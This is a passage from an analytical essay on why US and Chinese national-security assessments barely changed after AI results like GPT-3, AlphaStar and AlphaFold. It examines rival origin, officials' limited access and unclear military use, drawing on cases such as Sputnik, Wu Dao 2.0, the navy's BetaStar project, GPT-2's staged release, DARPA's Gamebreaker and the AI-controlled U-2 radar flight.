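| NATO AI strategy, October 2021 | No | First of its kind; principles for responsible use | €1 billion fund for new technology in general |
| National Defense Strategy, October 2022 | No | Pentagon to be a "fast-follower" in AI | Continuing budgets |

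All of these documents are public, and several are the unclassified parts of longer ones. The Pentagon published only summaries of its 2018 defence strategy and its AI strategy. Intelligence agencies brief Congress in both public and closed sessions, and NSCAI's openness policy did not cover classified material. Analysts may have written about GPT-3 or AlphaFold in classified papers, with names and dates that the public versions lack. They may also have tracked foreign attempts to copy the systems, or funded their own models from secret budgets. The lack of a public assessment in 2020 makes the record even less complete, because analysts would have had the most to say about the 2019 results in that year.

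Secrecy affects the three questions unequally. Governments can easily hide a citation, and a change of judgement almost as easily, but laws, published regulations and a large rise in open budgets are harder to hide. Classified papers could contain a reassessment that the public cannot see, but they cannot remove one from the public texts, so declassification could weaken the case that the results changed little but not strengthen it. A drastic secret change would still have to be reconciled with the Pentagon's public decision in October 2022 to let commercial firms lead in AI and follow them.

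## The view that the results lacked a rival state behind them

A threat assessment weighs both what a foreign actor can do and what it intends. An ally's missile does not worry assessors the way an enemy's does, because they do not expect the ally to fire it at them. One explanation for the unchanged assessments is that officials viewed the six AI results in the same way. All six came from British or American laboratories, so assessors in Washington and London saw no hostile intent behind them, however capable the systems were.

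On this view, the results may have been reassuring, since each one showed that the leading laboratories were in friendly countries. American officials tended to measure AI by the distance between the United States and China. Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chair, told a Senate hearing in February 2021 that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*. By that measure, GPT-3, released nine months earlier, added to the American lead. The fear of losing that lead came instead from the national AI plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

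### How governments watch for foreign technology

On this view, officials need not have been careless, because the law and the division of labour among agencies direct their attention abroad. American law defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people. It also bars the CIA from internal security work, to protect Americans from their own spies. An analyst assigned to Chinese computing has no reason to write about a company in San Francisco. DeepMind was legally foreign because it was British, but Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners and DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, is American.

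In October 2000 Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to monitor how trade with China affects American security and to report on it every year. Congress also requires the Department of Defense to report every year on the Chinese armed forces, as it did in the *2022 China Military Power Report*. No permanent body was required to tell Congress each year what American AI companies could do.

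The government had a second source of knowledge about earlier military technologies because it paid for the work, and officials who funded a radar or a rocket engine read the progress reports. Andrew Bowne's doctoral thesis on Pentagon purchasing, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), contrasts technologies the government funded for national security with AI, which commercial firms mostly fund and advance for civilian customers. A result such as GPT-3 therefore reached the government neither through the intelligence agencies, for which it was too domestic, nor through progress reports, because no Pentagon programme manager had paid for it.

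Less than four weeks after DeepMind published the AlphaZero paper, a book on Xi Jinping's shelf caught the attention of Pentagon leaders, according to the former official Mark Beall. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to AI researchers, Beall (2025) recalled watching Xi's New Year address for 2018 from his office and seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, on the shelf behind Xi. He called it "a very clear sign to us in the leadership of the Defense Department" of what was at stake. Anyone could buy the book, so it revealed nothing about what China could build, but it did suggest what Xi cared about, and assessors watch intent as closely as capability. Beall was speaking seven years later and urging his audience to take China seriously, so the story may have become neater in retelling. Earlier in the speech, he described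 the contest with China as "the race we understand" and the race towards AGI as alien to American strategic thinking.

The lack of a rival state behind the results explains some documents much better than others. It fits the intelligence chiefs' threat assessments, which are entirely about foreign dangers. But members of the NSCAI cited the GPT-3 paper and still expected general AI to be decades away. Since they knew about the result, they must have had another reason for not revising their forecast.

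### Sputnik

The best-known precedent for the rival-origin view is the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In *“Sputnik-like” Events*, a chapter in a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory book on disruptive technologies, Ron Lehman (2016) notes that experts had expected the launch and that the satellite had no immediate military use. Washington was alarmed anyway, so technical surprise or usefulness does not seem to explain its reaction.

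The United States reacted to Sputnik on a huge scale. Eighteen days after the launch of the second Sputnik, President Eisenhower upgraded his scientific advisory committee and moved it into the White House. Within months the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, and ten months after the first launch Congress replaced the old aeronautics committee with NASA. The National Defense Education Act paid for the training of scientists and engineers, and the budget of the National Science Foundation rose by 271 per cent in one year. The Pentagon also sped up its Polaris programme, which put nuclear missiles on submarines. Engineers cut an unfinished attack submarine in two and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. The boats went on patrol in 1960, about five years earlier than a new design would have allowed.

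American achievements in the same months made much less impression. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, went up on 31 January 1958 and discovered the Van Allen radiation belts, an important scientific finding. In Lehman's account, the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead overshadowed the discovery.

Yet nationality was only one of several differences between Sputnik and the six AI results. The United States had announced a satellite and led the public to expect it to be first. Officials then belittled the Soviet launch, which sounded like sour grapes, and on 6 December their own rocket blew up on the launch pad. Above all, newspapers and politicians read the satellite as a sign of missiles that could reach America, and the fear of a "missile gap" lasted into the presidential election of 1960. Lehman treats all of these as causes. Sputnik therefore shows that a rival's demonstration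 can move a government to act before anyone has found a use for it, but in this case the rival had also publicly beaten the United States, using a rocket that frightened people.

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), Gregory Allen argued that Sputnik alarmed Americans because it revealed both that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. An American AI result could show Washington that AI was critical, but never that the United States was behind. Allen thought China had already had its Sputnik moment in AI because of a Western laboratory's work.

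### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game the Chinese have played for thousands of years. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. On 20 July the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for making China a world leader in AI theory, technology and use by 2030. Many writers link these events, saying that a Western machine humbled China at its own game and Beijing responded with a national strategy. The NSCAI made a shorter version of this claim when it remarked that Go had shocked other nations into action.

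Much of the story's support comes from one newspaper interview. Quartz reported in 2017 that *The New York Times* had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI, and that they said the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Others repeated the claim in stronger forms. An article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2017), reported the same two professors as saying that the games had spurred China's politicians to invest. By December, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) was citing the *Times* for the claim that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. The investor Kai-Fu Lee gave the story its widest audience in his book *AI Superpowers*, which noted that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game.

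The plan came only two months after the match with Ke Jie, too soon for the match to have produced it. Experts from across the Chinese bureaucracy had to draft it first. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, written around the Wuzhen match, reports that the government had added AI to its innovation strategy for 2030 earlier that year. It also mentions a pledge to invest about $15 billion in the AI industry by 2018. China had been signalling its interest in AI since 2013.

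The 2016 match is a better candidate, since it left the drafters more than a year. The Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* reproduces an article in which Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, described the match as a watershed because it was broadcast all over China. The way officials handled the second match suggests that they had noticed the effect of the first. The media scholar Gabriele de Seta recounts that the authorities forbade websites to cover the Wuzhen games in any form, including written commentary, and lifted the ban only in September 2018. The censors probably feared that the sight of a Chinese champion losing to an American company's program would hurt national pride.

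Specialists in Chinese policy have explained the plan without treating AlphaGo as its main cause. *AI Policy and China*, from DigiChina, the Stanford project that translated the plan, offers several readings. One treats the plan as a product of China's tradition of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its authors. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (August 2017) describes a country already full of AI conferences, chatbot companies and self-driving car projects, as part of a worldwide enthusiasm. AlphaGo probably gave the plan's supporters a striking argument, which may have won them more money and attention. The testimony of two anonymous advisers, who worked in the field that stood to benefit, does not establish that the plan would have looked very different without the match.

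### The six results seen from Beijing

For Chinese assessors, each of the six results came from a rival state. If that were enough to cause a reassessment, AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GPT-3 should have alarmed Beijing at least as much as AlphaGo did. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played video games that resemble war more closely than Go does, and GPT-3 was more general than any game-playing program.

Evidence of a Chinese reaction to the game programs is circumstantial, and there is no testimony from an adviser like that for AlphaGo. According to the Pentagon's annual report *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021), the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had by 2020 funded AI projects on strategic and tactical recommendations, wargames for training and social media analysis. China's science ministry planned to spend about $85 million on AI research in 2020,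 on 22 tasks that included swarms of machines and decision-making. A program that commands armies in StarCraft would be an obvious model for some of this work, but the Pentagon did not trace any of it to AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

Chinese military interest in AI also predated AlphaZero and AlphaStar. In *Battlefield Singularity* (November 2017), Elsa Kania used Chinese-language documents to study how Chinese leaders hoped to use AI in war. The report came out a month before AlphaZero and more than a year before AlphaStar. The wargame projects of 2020 could have grown out of those earlier plans even if DeepMind had never worked on StarCraft.

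GPT-3 has a more visible Chinese counterpart. On 1 June 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model that worked with both text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and slightly more than the 1.6 trillion of a Google model from January. The academy received government money, according to Coco Feng's *Beijing-funded AI researchers surpass Google and OpenAI with new language processing model*. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented the model as a signal of the country's ambition to lead the world in AI. Western reporters immediately compared it with GPT-3, as in Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*.

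Rivalry is not the only possible reason that public money followed GPT-3 in China. In the week of the announcement, VentureBeat listed other models in the style of GPT-3 from Russia's Sberbank, the French company LightOn and South Korea's Naver. Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, called this pattern "model diffusion". France and South Korea are American allies, and their companies had ordinary commercial and scientific reasons to build such models. Chinese researchers may have copied GPT-3 for the same reasons.

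Chinese leaders were meanwhile worried about the American government's actions rather than American laboratories. According to the Pentagon's summary, at the end of 2020 they complained of restricted technology markets and called for domestic innovation in "choke point" technologies such as semiconductors. One text on AI that top officials heard, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, also presents AI as a matter between states. It moves quickly from the birth of the field in 1956 to the national AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia.

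The weak trail of evidence has at least three possible causes. Chinese military assessments are mostly secret, so their absence from public view is even weaker evidence than in the American case. Go had a place in Chinese culture that StarCraft and English prose did not. And Beijing had already made its major reassessment in 2017. A government that has announced that it intends to lead the world in AI, and knows that it is behind, learns little from another American success. Allen's two conditions had been met before the first of the six results appeared. The last explanation preserves the rival-origin view but weakens it, because it implies that a rival's achievement matters most to a government that has not yet committed itself.

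### Wu Dao 2.0 seen from Washington

Wu Dao 2.0 allows a test of this view because, unlike GPT-3, it had what Americans saw as a rival state behind it. It came from a state-funded institute in Beijing, and its makers counted it as the largest model in the world. American assessors had eighteen months to respond to it before the end of 2022.

The Pentagon's first China report after the announcement appeared in November 2021. Its chapter on technology does not mention Wu Dao, but the omission proves almost nothing. The chapter mostly covers 2020, and its drafters wrote that they did not yet have the full text of China's new five-year plan, which Beijing published in March 2021. They had probably finished most of the chapter before the model existed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), from the same month, covers subjects ranging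 from Chinese nuclear forces to Latin America and Hong Kong. It has a heading for the Communist Party's technological ambitions but none for AI. The intelligence chiefs' threat assessment of February 2022 discussed Chinese technology in general terms.

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2022), published by the Department of Defense that November, described Chinese researchers as "world leaders in certain AI applications, such as facial recognition and natural language processing". The corresponding chapter of the 2021 edition had no such judgement. Natural language processing is the branch of AI to which Wu Dao and GPT-3 belong, and the timing is consistent with Wu Dao having prompted the change.

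But American officials had held a similar opinion before Wu Dao existed. In July 2020, Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that China had the most advanced capabilities in facial recognition for surveillance and text analysis for censorship (The Washington Times, 2020). The Pentagon paired the same two fields in 2022, which suggests that its statement reflected an established view. Mulchandani attributed the gap to the American constitution, which he said would not let the armed forces build such systems, and did not think China was ahead in engineering skill. He said the United States still led in the most important military uses of AI.

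The omission of Wu Dao is more significant because, in the same chapter, the Pentagon reported that China had built a quantum computer able to beat a conventional supercomputer on one specific problem. That was also a laboratory demonstration with no immediate military use. Its inclusion seems to fit the rival-origin view, but the omission of a language model larger than any American one does not.

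Doubts about Wu Dao's quality are a plausible reason. Its parameter count exaggerated its size relative to GPT-3, which uses all its parameters for every word it processes. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters among sub-networks and uses only a few sub-networks for each word. Such a model can have ten times as many parameters without doing ten times as much calculation. Outsiders also had far less evidence about what Wu Dao could do than Brown and colleagues had published about GPT-3, and there was no service like OpenAI's where thousands of developers could try it. American assessors may have examined the model and found it unimpressive. They may equally have missed it, or seen it as a copy that confirmed the American lead, which Feng attributed to dominance in semiconductors.

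If assessors judged that Wu Dao was weak, the case offers little evidence about whether a model's origin in a rival state matters, because a poor model should not change an assessment whoever builds it. If they never looked closely, they overlooked even a rival's language model, so the nationality of GPT-3's makers cannot be the main reason they passed over GPT-3. The public documents do not show which happened. A copy that arrived a year late would also have failed Allen's second condition, since it gave Americans no reason to think they were behind.

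The Pentagon's later reporting fits a version of the view in which the gap between rivals matters more than where any one result came from. In December 2025, after a year that began with the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's newest China report discussed large language models. Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese progress in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models.

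## The view that officials could not try the systems themselves

American officials had little except its makers' claims by which to judge Wu Dao 2.0, and they were not much better placed to judge most of the six American and British systems. They could read the papers, watch the matches and look at samples of text, but they could rarely give a system a task of their own. On this view, assessments stayed the same because officials lacked hands-on access. People treat a new ability as one more claim from a company until they have used it, and only then start to change their plans.

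### The belief gap

The best evidence for this view is an OpenAI paper in *AI and International Security*, for which Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior people in national security, economics and science about how AI might affect relations between states. They thank 18 people by name, including Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. One unnamed expert told them, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." They concluded that better briefings would not be enough, and that decision-makers also needed places to experiment safely with the technology for their own purposes.

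Shanahan said that decision-makers hear from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it cannot add four-digit numbers. In 2020, people without access to GPT-3 had to decide which commentator to trust, but anyone with access could have checked the second claim in a few minutes and found that the model got some four-digit sums right and most wrong.

Trying a system can persuade people when reading about it does not, partly because they choose the questions. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published hand-picked samples and acknowledged that getting a good one usually took a few tries. An intelligence analyst would want to know how the model handled the analyst's own material, which no sample or benchmark table covered. Using a system also shows how it fails. OpenAI listed some of GPT-2's failures, such as repetition, abrupt changes of subject and descriptions of fires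 burning under water. A reader cannot easily tell from such a list how often the failures happen or whether they would matter in a particular job. Someone who has used the model for an afternoon has a fair idea of both, and may be less impressed as a result.

A working system also helps a junior analyst convince a superior. An analyst who has read a paper can only write a memo about it, and the superior then has to trust both the analyst's judgement and the laboratory's honesty. If the analyst can give the superior access to the system, the superior can test it with a question instead of relying on either.

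The interviews are weaker evidence about 2020 than they first appear. OpenAI sells access to AI models, so it benefits if governments decide that their officials need more of it. Pruet and colleagues did not publish their questions or say how many interviewees agreed with the unnamed expert. They were also writing in 2026, when by their own estimate about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models. If a belief gap persisted despite that use, ordinary access to a chatbot does not close it, and the claim must be narrowed to say that officials need to try AI on their own work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told the interviewers that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well an organisation absorbs it, and compared an unprepared one to a diner with his jaw wired shut. Such an organisation would be slow to use AI even if its officials believed everything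 they had read about it.

### BetaStar

In the summer of 2019 a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington tried to build its own copy of AlphaStar, one of the six systems. DeepMind had not released AlphaStar, and its full paper did not appear until October. *BETASTAR* (Smith, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) says the team worked from the "incomplete information" in a DeepMind blog post. Two of the six authors worked at the laboratory, and the other four were summer interns, one of them from the Loudoun Academy of Science, a school in Virginia.

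Smith and colleagues believed that automating strategic decisions could "revolutionize warfare". They wanted to put a program like AlphaStar into the Next Generation Threat System, a navy simulator used in training pilots, where it would act as a demanding opponent, help to assess threats and perhaps discover tactics for people to study. Evan Reilly, one of the interns, also designed a StarCraft map of the hunt for smugglers in the Gulf of Mexico and the eastern Pacific. Two scouts stand for patrol aircraft and one slow unit for the ship that makes the arrest. Three command centres, which can each scan a small area for one second at a time, stand for satellites. The smuggler is faster than all of its pursuers. The team left this scenario for a later study.

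DeepMind had published software that lets a program play StarCraft, along with seven small exercises called mini-games. The interns spent their first weeks repairing an outdated public program that used this software. The repaired program ran, but it could not learn even the easiest exercise, in which a soldier walks to a marked spot. The navy's version seemed to be learning at first, then stopped improving. Other researchers' programs had mastered the exercise in about 1,000 attempts. The team scrapped most of this work and switched to another public program, which learned the exercise in 600 to 1,000 attempts.

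The team then sped up learning by changing the reward. In the original exercise, the program scored only when the soldier reached the spot. Reilly rewrote the scoring so that the program gained points each second for moving closer and lost them for moving away. Ten copies trained this way needed about 65 attempts on average.

The hardest exercise was to produce as many soldiers as possible, which first requires gathering minerals and putting up the right buildings. A program acting at random produced about 2.5 soldiers per attempt. Reilly gave the learning program small rewards for the intermediate steps, and after 2,663 attempts it produced about 2.8. Soon afterwards it began to hoard minerals and do nothing else. Reilly added a penalty for hoarding, but a new copy trained from scratch hoarded anyway. The older copy did better, producing about ten soldiers after another 5,000 attempts under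 the original scoring.

Other parts of the project got stuck. AlphaStar needs a memory because much of the battlefield is out of sight, so another intern, Regina Wang, added a type called an LSTM. This lengthened each attempt from about three seconds to fifteen minutes, which she later cut to ten minutes. She then tried a transformer, the newer network design also used in GPT-2, which took only about ten seconds per attempt. But she had to place it near the end of the network, because the data at earlier stages was too large for the laboratory's machines.

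The interns also made little progress with the two methods that had taken AlphaStar to a high level, imitation of human players and competition between copies of the program. Luke Veenhuis extracted descriptions of recorded games, such as the map, the result and the players' ratings, but the team never trained a program on the games themselves, which Wang thought might not be worth the effort. Alex Saam tried to have two programs learn by playing each other, but training stalled on the second one and he ran out of time.

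BetaStar never came close to AlphaStar's level of play at StarCraft. Wang described it as a replication of AlphaStar's early stages and blamed the gap on a lack of computing power. Veenhuis wrote that computation on DeepMind's scale was not easy to find at the navy's laboratory.

The project supports the access view in one respect. Six people spent a summer on groundwork that DeepMind had finished long before, and they still could not see how a program of AlphaStar's quality would handle a navy problem. But a copy of AlphaStar would have been of limited help, because it could play only StarCraft. It would have needed retraining to hunt smugglers or fly against trainee pilots, and the laboratory lacked the computing power for that.

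BetaStar also counts against the idea that officials must use a system before they can believe in it. Smith and colleagues had never run AlphaStar, but a blog post was enough to persuade them that it mattered for war. Senior officials did not publicly adopt this view. The team's memorandum is a technical record of what worked and what failed, with a plan to continue, and none of the defence strategies or threat assessments that followed mentioned AlphaStar.

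### GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2 is a better test because OpenAI widened access to it in steps, on known dates. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It held back the training data, the training code and the larger versions' weights (the trained parameters needed to run them). OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

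Some critics objected to being asked to take the danger on trust. That month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wrote that OpenAI's release strategy could have been much better and warned of the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Officials, like everyone else outside the company, could not check OpenAI's warning and could easily take it for publicity.

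In May 2019, OpenAI released the second-smallest version of GPT-2 and said it would publish larger versions gradually, meanwhile sharing them with selected partners in AI and security. It had considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others might publish something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the models. It judged that many groups could already train a system as good as the May version. It also released about 250,000 text samples for each version and sampling setting, so that outsiders could study the output of models they could not run.

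Also in May, according to OpenAI, Adam King launched TalktoTransformer.com, a website where anyone could try the newly released models. From then on, an official could use a weaker version of GPT-2 in a web browser without any technical skill.

In August, OpenAI released the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Four partners were studying this version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's output, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its writing. In one of Cornell's groups, 72 per cent of people found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would, which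 favored the model.

By August OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, describes how an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and meant to release it in open defiance. When OpenAI reviewed the matter that month, nobody had yet published a full-size model.

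OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, partly because the last step up in size seemed to add little danger. On Cornell's ten-point scale for the credibility of the model's writing, the May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72, and the full model only slightly higher. OpenAI's own software detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

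After releasing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud. The GPT-3 paper, by Brown and colleagues, reported that talk of misusing language models rose and fell with press coverage, and that they had found no successful misuse. They also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed hacking groups. The analysts saw no discernible change in those groups' operations since GPT-2, and judged that language models might not be worth a large investment because nobody had convincingly shown that they produced text better than existing methods.

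### The waiting list for GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model only through its API, for which it gave three reasons. It wanted revenue to pay for its research. Most organisations lacked the expertise and money to run such large models. It could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not recall a model that people had downloaded. Once approved, a user could try the model on almost any task in English. According to the access view, this kind of open-ended testing is persuasive.

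OpenAI's terms of access to GPT-3 suited commercial developers better than intelligence analysts. The company reserved the right to end access for spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns. When it abolished the waiting list in November 2021, its rules also barred users from knowingly generating deceptive content, malware and political campaign material, among other things. An analyst testing how much GPT-3 would help a hostile propagandist would have had to break these rules or get an exemption as a researcher. OpenAI admitted some researchers, and the Middlebury Institute had produced results by September 2020, but the company was then giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Users also had to send their text to a private company's computers, which in practice ruled out testing the model on classified material.

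Many people nevertheless got through the waiting list. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API. In March 2021, the month of the NSCAI's final report, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 apps, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. One of the commissioners, Eric Horvitz, was a senior scientist at Microsoft, which had licensed GPT-3 six months earlier. He may never have used the model himself, but the commission could surely have arranged a demonstration through him. For the NSCAI, at least, lack of access is a poor explanation for why it left its forecast on general AI unchanged.

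### Public weights, unchanged assessments

The assessments did not begin to change when the systems became available, as they should have if lack of access had been holding them back. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November 2019 and AlphaFold's code from July 2021, and developers could sign up for GPT-3 from November 2021. The American threat assessments of 2021 and 2022 still mentioned none of these systems, and the defence strategy of October 2022 left AI to commercial firms. The NSCAI's citations did not follow ease of access either. The commission cited GPT-3, which few people could use when the draft appeared, but gave less prominence to GPT-2, which the public had been able to download for more than a year.

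Defenders of the access view can reply that officials may not have used a system even when it was available. Running one took skilled staff, suitable hardware and permission to install it on a government network. The evidence is stronger for some of these obstacles than for others.

Lack of skill was an obstacle. BetaStar shows that even people with some knowledge of machine learning could lose a lot of time. Besides the weeks spent on outdated code, Smith and colleagues recorded that Saam completed none of his planned experiments on rewards, partly because a server had the wrong version of the Python programming language. Few offices that write threat assessments would have had staff who could fix such problems.

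Hardware was less of an obstacle than BetaStar suggests. The navy team lacked the computing power to train a program, but running one that somebody else has trained takes far less. The full GPT-2 could run on a single good graphics card. Hardware was a serious obstacle with AlphaStar, which the navy would have had to retrain, and with GPT-3, which OpenAI called very expensive to run.

A lack of permission could plausibly have stopped officials from trying the systems, but there is little public evidence that it did. After completing the required government training courses and getting accounts on the laboratory's servers, the navy interns used public software from DeepMind and OpenAI and installed StarCraft. Rules are probably much stricter on the classified networks where intelligence analysts work, but an analyst curious about GPT-2 could have tried it on a home computer.

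Officials needed only a browser to use TalktoTransformer or the AlphaFold database, so none of the three obstacles applied. These cases suggest that hands-on access persuades people only when they can judge the output. The database shows a protein's predicted shape, but only a biologist can tell whether the prediction is useful or surprising. Anyone can judge a paragraph of English, but a person who tried GPT-2 on TalktoTransformer in 2019 would have found it fluent on familiar subjects and poor on technical ones. After trying it, an official could reasonably have left the assessment unchanged.

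GPT-3 is therefore the best evidence for the access view. Its output was easy to judge and much better than GPT-2's, and for about seventeen months most people had to wait for permission to use it. But the assessments did not visibly change in the year after the waiting list ended. The access view can explain that year only if officials needed something as easy to use as ChatGPT, the free chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, rather than a service for software developers.

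Officials may also have left the systems untried because they already considered them unimportant. An agency interested in GPT-3 could have asked OpenAI or Microsoft for a trial. Military teams did get outside AI working when they had a use in mind. In December 2020, for example, the US Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane with software adapted from an algorithm that DeepMind had published.

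## The view that the results had no clear military use

Most officials who heard about the six results probably had no military use in mind for them, although the team behind the U-2 flight did for DeepMind's algorithm. This may also explain why the assessments did not change. Armed forces value a technology for the missions it changes, such as hunting submarines or shooting down aircraft, and playing games, writing prose and predicting the shapes of proteins are not military missions.

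On this view, the problem was how institutions work, more than any official's lack of imagination. A military mission has a responsible office, a budget, and officers whose careers depend on doing it well. When a new technology might help, that office can ask for money, and intelligence analysts can work out what would happen if an enemy had the technology first. Project Maven began this way, with a backlog of drone video, but no office had a similar need for a program that played chess.

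Asking which mission a technology changes is a sensible way to choose which results to report, because laboratories publish thousands of surprising results every year and a report on all of them would not help a minister. The question works well for a quieter submarine engine but badly for a general method that happens to be demonstrated first on a board game.

If this view is right, officials should have seen little resemblance between the six results and the work of armed forces or intelligence services. A result with an obvious military analogy should also have changed official judgements. Both predictions can be checked against the record.

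### Gamebreaker

Officials did see a resemblance between the game programs and warfare. DARPA was then promoting "mosaic" warfare, in which a commander can combine many scattered units, crewed and uncrewed, in new ways. In describing a small programme called Gamebreaker, DARPA predicted that an "AlphaMosaic" would one day search simulated battles for the best strategies and tactics, as AlphaGo and AlphaStar had done in their own games. It said that good enough simulations did not yet exist.

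DARPA's Gamebreaker programme had the unusual aim of finding ways to unbalance games, rather than playing them well. A game is balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Game companies work hard to achieve this because lopsided games bore people, but armed forces want the opposite. DARPA asked its teams to model mathematically what makes a game balanced, then use the model to find the units, tactics or rule changes that would upset the balance most. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, the programme's manager, hoped to apply the method to the Pentagon's own war games if it worked on commercial ones.

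Nine teams began work on 5 May 2020, according to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020). Each chose two games and, once its AI had broken the first, had to test that AI on the second to show that the method worked on more than one game. Five teams picked StarCraft II, in which AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level six months earlier. They included Purdue University, the arms manufacturer BAE, and Heron Systems, a small software company in Maryland. Other teams picked a football simulator or a strategy game about the Second World War.

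The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman chose the game closest to a real war, *Command: Modern Operations*, which simulates air and naval campaigns with units based on real ships, aircraft and missiles. Players see a submarine that is out of sonar range only at the place where it was last detected. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, Northrop could replace the game's public estimates of missile speeds and sensor ranges with more accurate secret ones. Its engineers hoped the AI would reveal assumptions that weapon designers had made without noticing.

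Breaking Defense called the $1 million contract "almost minuscule" by Pentagon standards. That figure probably covers only Northrop's share, since the article is about its contract. Even if all nine teams received as much, the programme would have cost about $9 million, at a time when the Pentagon was spending more on research than ever before. John Breeden, a technology columnist who had played computer war games for most of his life, doubted the plan in Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games*. He argued that commercial games rarely have lasting flaws, because players find them and developers fix them, and that games differ too much for one method to beat them all. DARPA now lists Gamebreaker as complete.

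DARPA funds small projects like this to find out whether an idea deserves more money, so the small budget does not mean that the agency thought little of the analogy with AlphaStar. It does limit the analogy's influence, because a programme manager with a few million dollars can pay people to explore an idea but does not write the defence strategy.

### A spy plane's radar

The U-2 flight went further by putting MuZero, a descendant of AlphaZero that DeepMind described in late 2019, into a military aircraft. AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules of the game it is playing. MuZero isn't given the rules, so it learns a model of what each action leads to and uses that model to search ahead. This makes it better suited to problems outside games, where nobody can write down exactly what will happen next.

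The air force's U-2 Federal Laboratory, a software team working with the reconnaissance aircraft, turned the use of the plane's radar into a game. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the program scored points for finding enemy targets and lost them if the enemy shot down the U-2 in the simulation. It went through more than half a million training runs. Like AlphaZero, it started without knowing how to play, and some of its early assumptions were absurd. According to an account carried by ELE Times, it at first treated the enemy's air defences as a threat to the enemy's own aircraft.

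On 15 December 2020 the program, which the air force named ARTUµ after the robot in *Star Wars*, flew on a U-2 from Beale Air Force Base in California. The pilot, a major with the call sign Vudu, handed the sensors over to ARTUµ after take-off, and the program was also responsible for "tactical navigation", according to the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*. The exercise simulated a missile strike. ARTUµ needed the radar to look for enemy missile launchers, and the pilot needed it to look for aircraft that might attack him. A second computer program played the opposing side.

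ARTUµ decided how to divide the radar between the two searches, and the pilot could not overrule it. Will Roper, the air force's head of acquisition, compared the arrangement to an electrical breaker box, according to TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020). The software gave ARTUµ full control of the radar and cut it off from the aircraft's other systems. Roper called ARTUµ the flight's mission commander, but Vudu, the pilot, described its role as "very narrow" and said that he was still very much the pilot in command.

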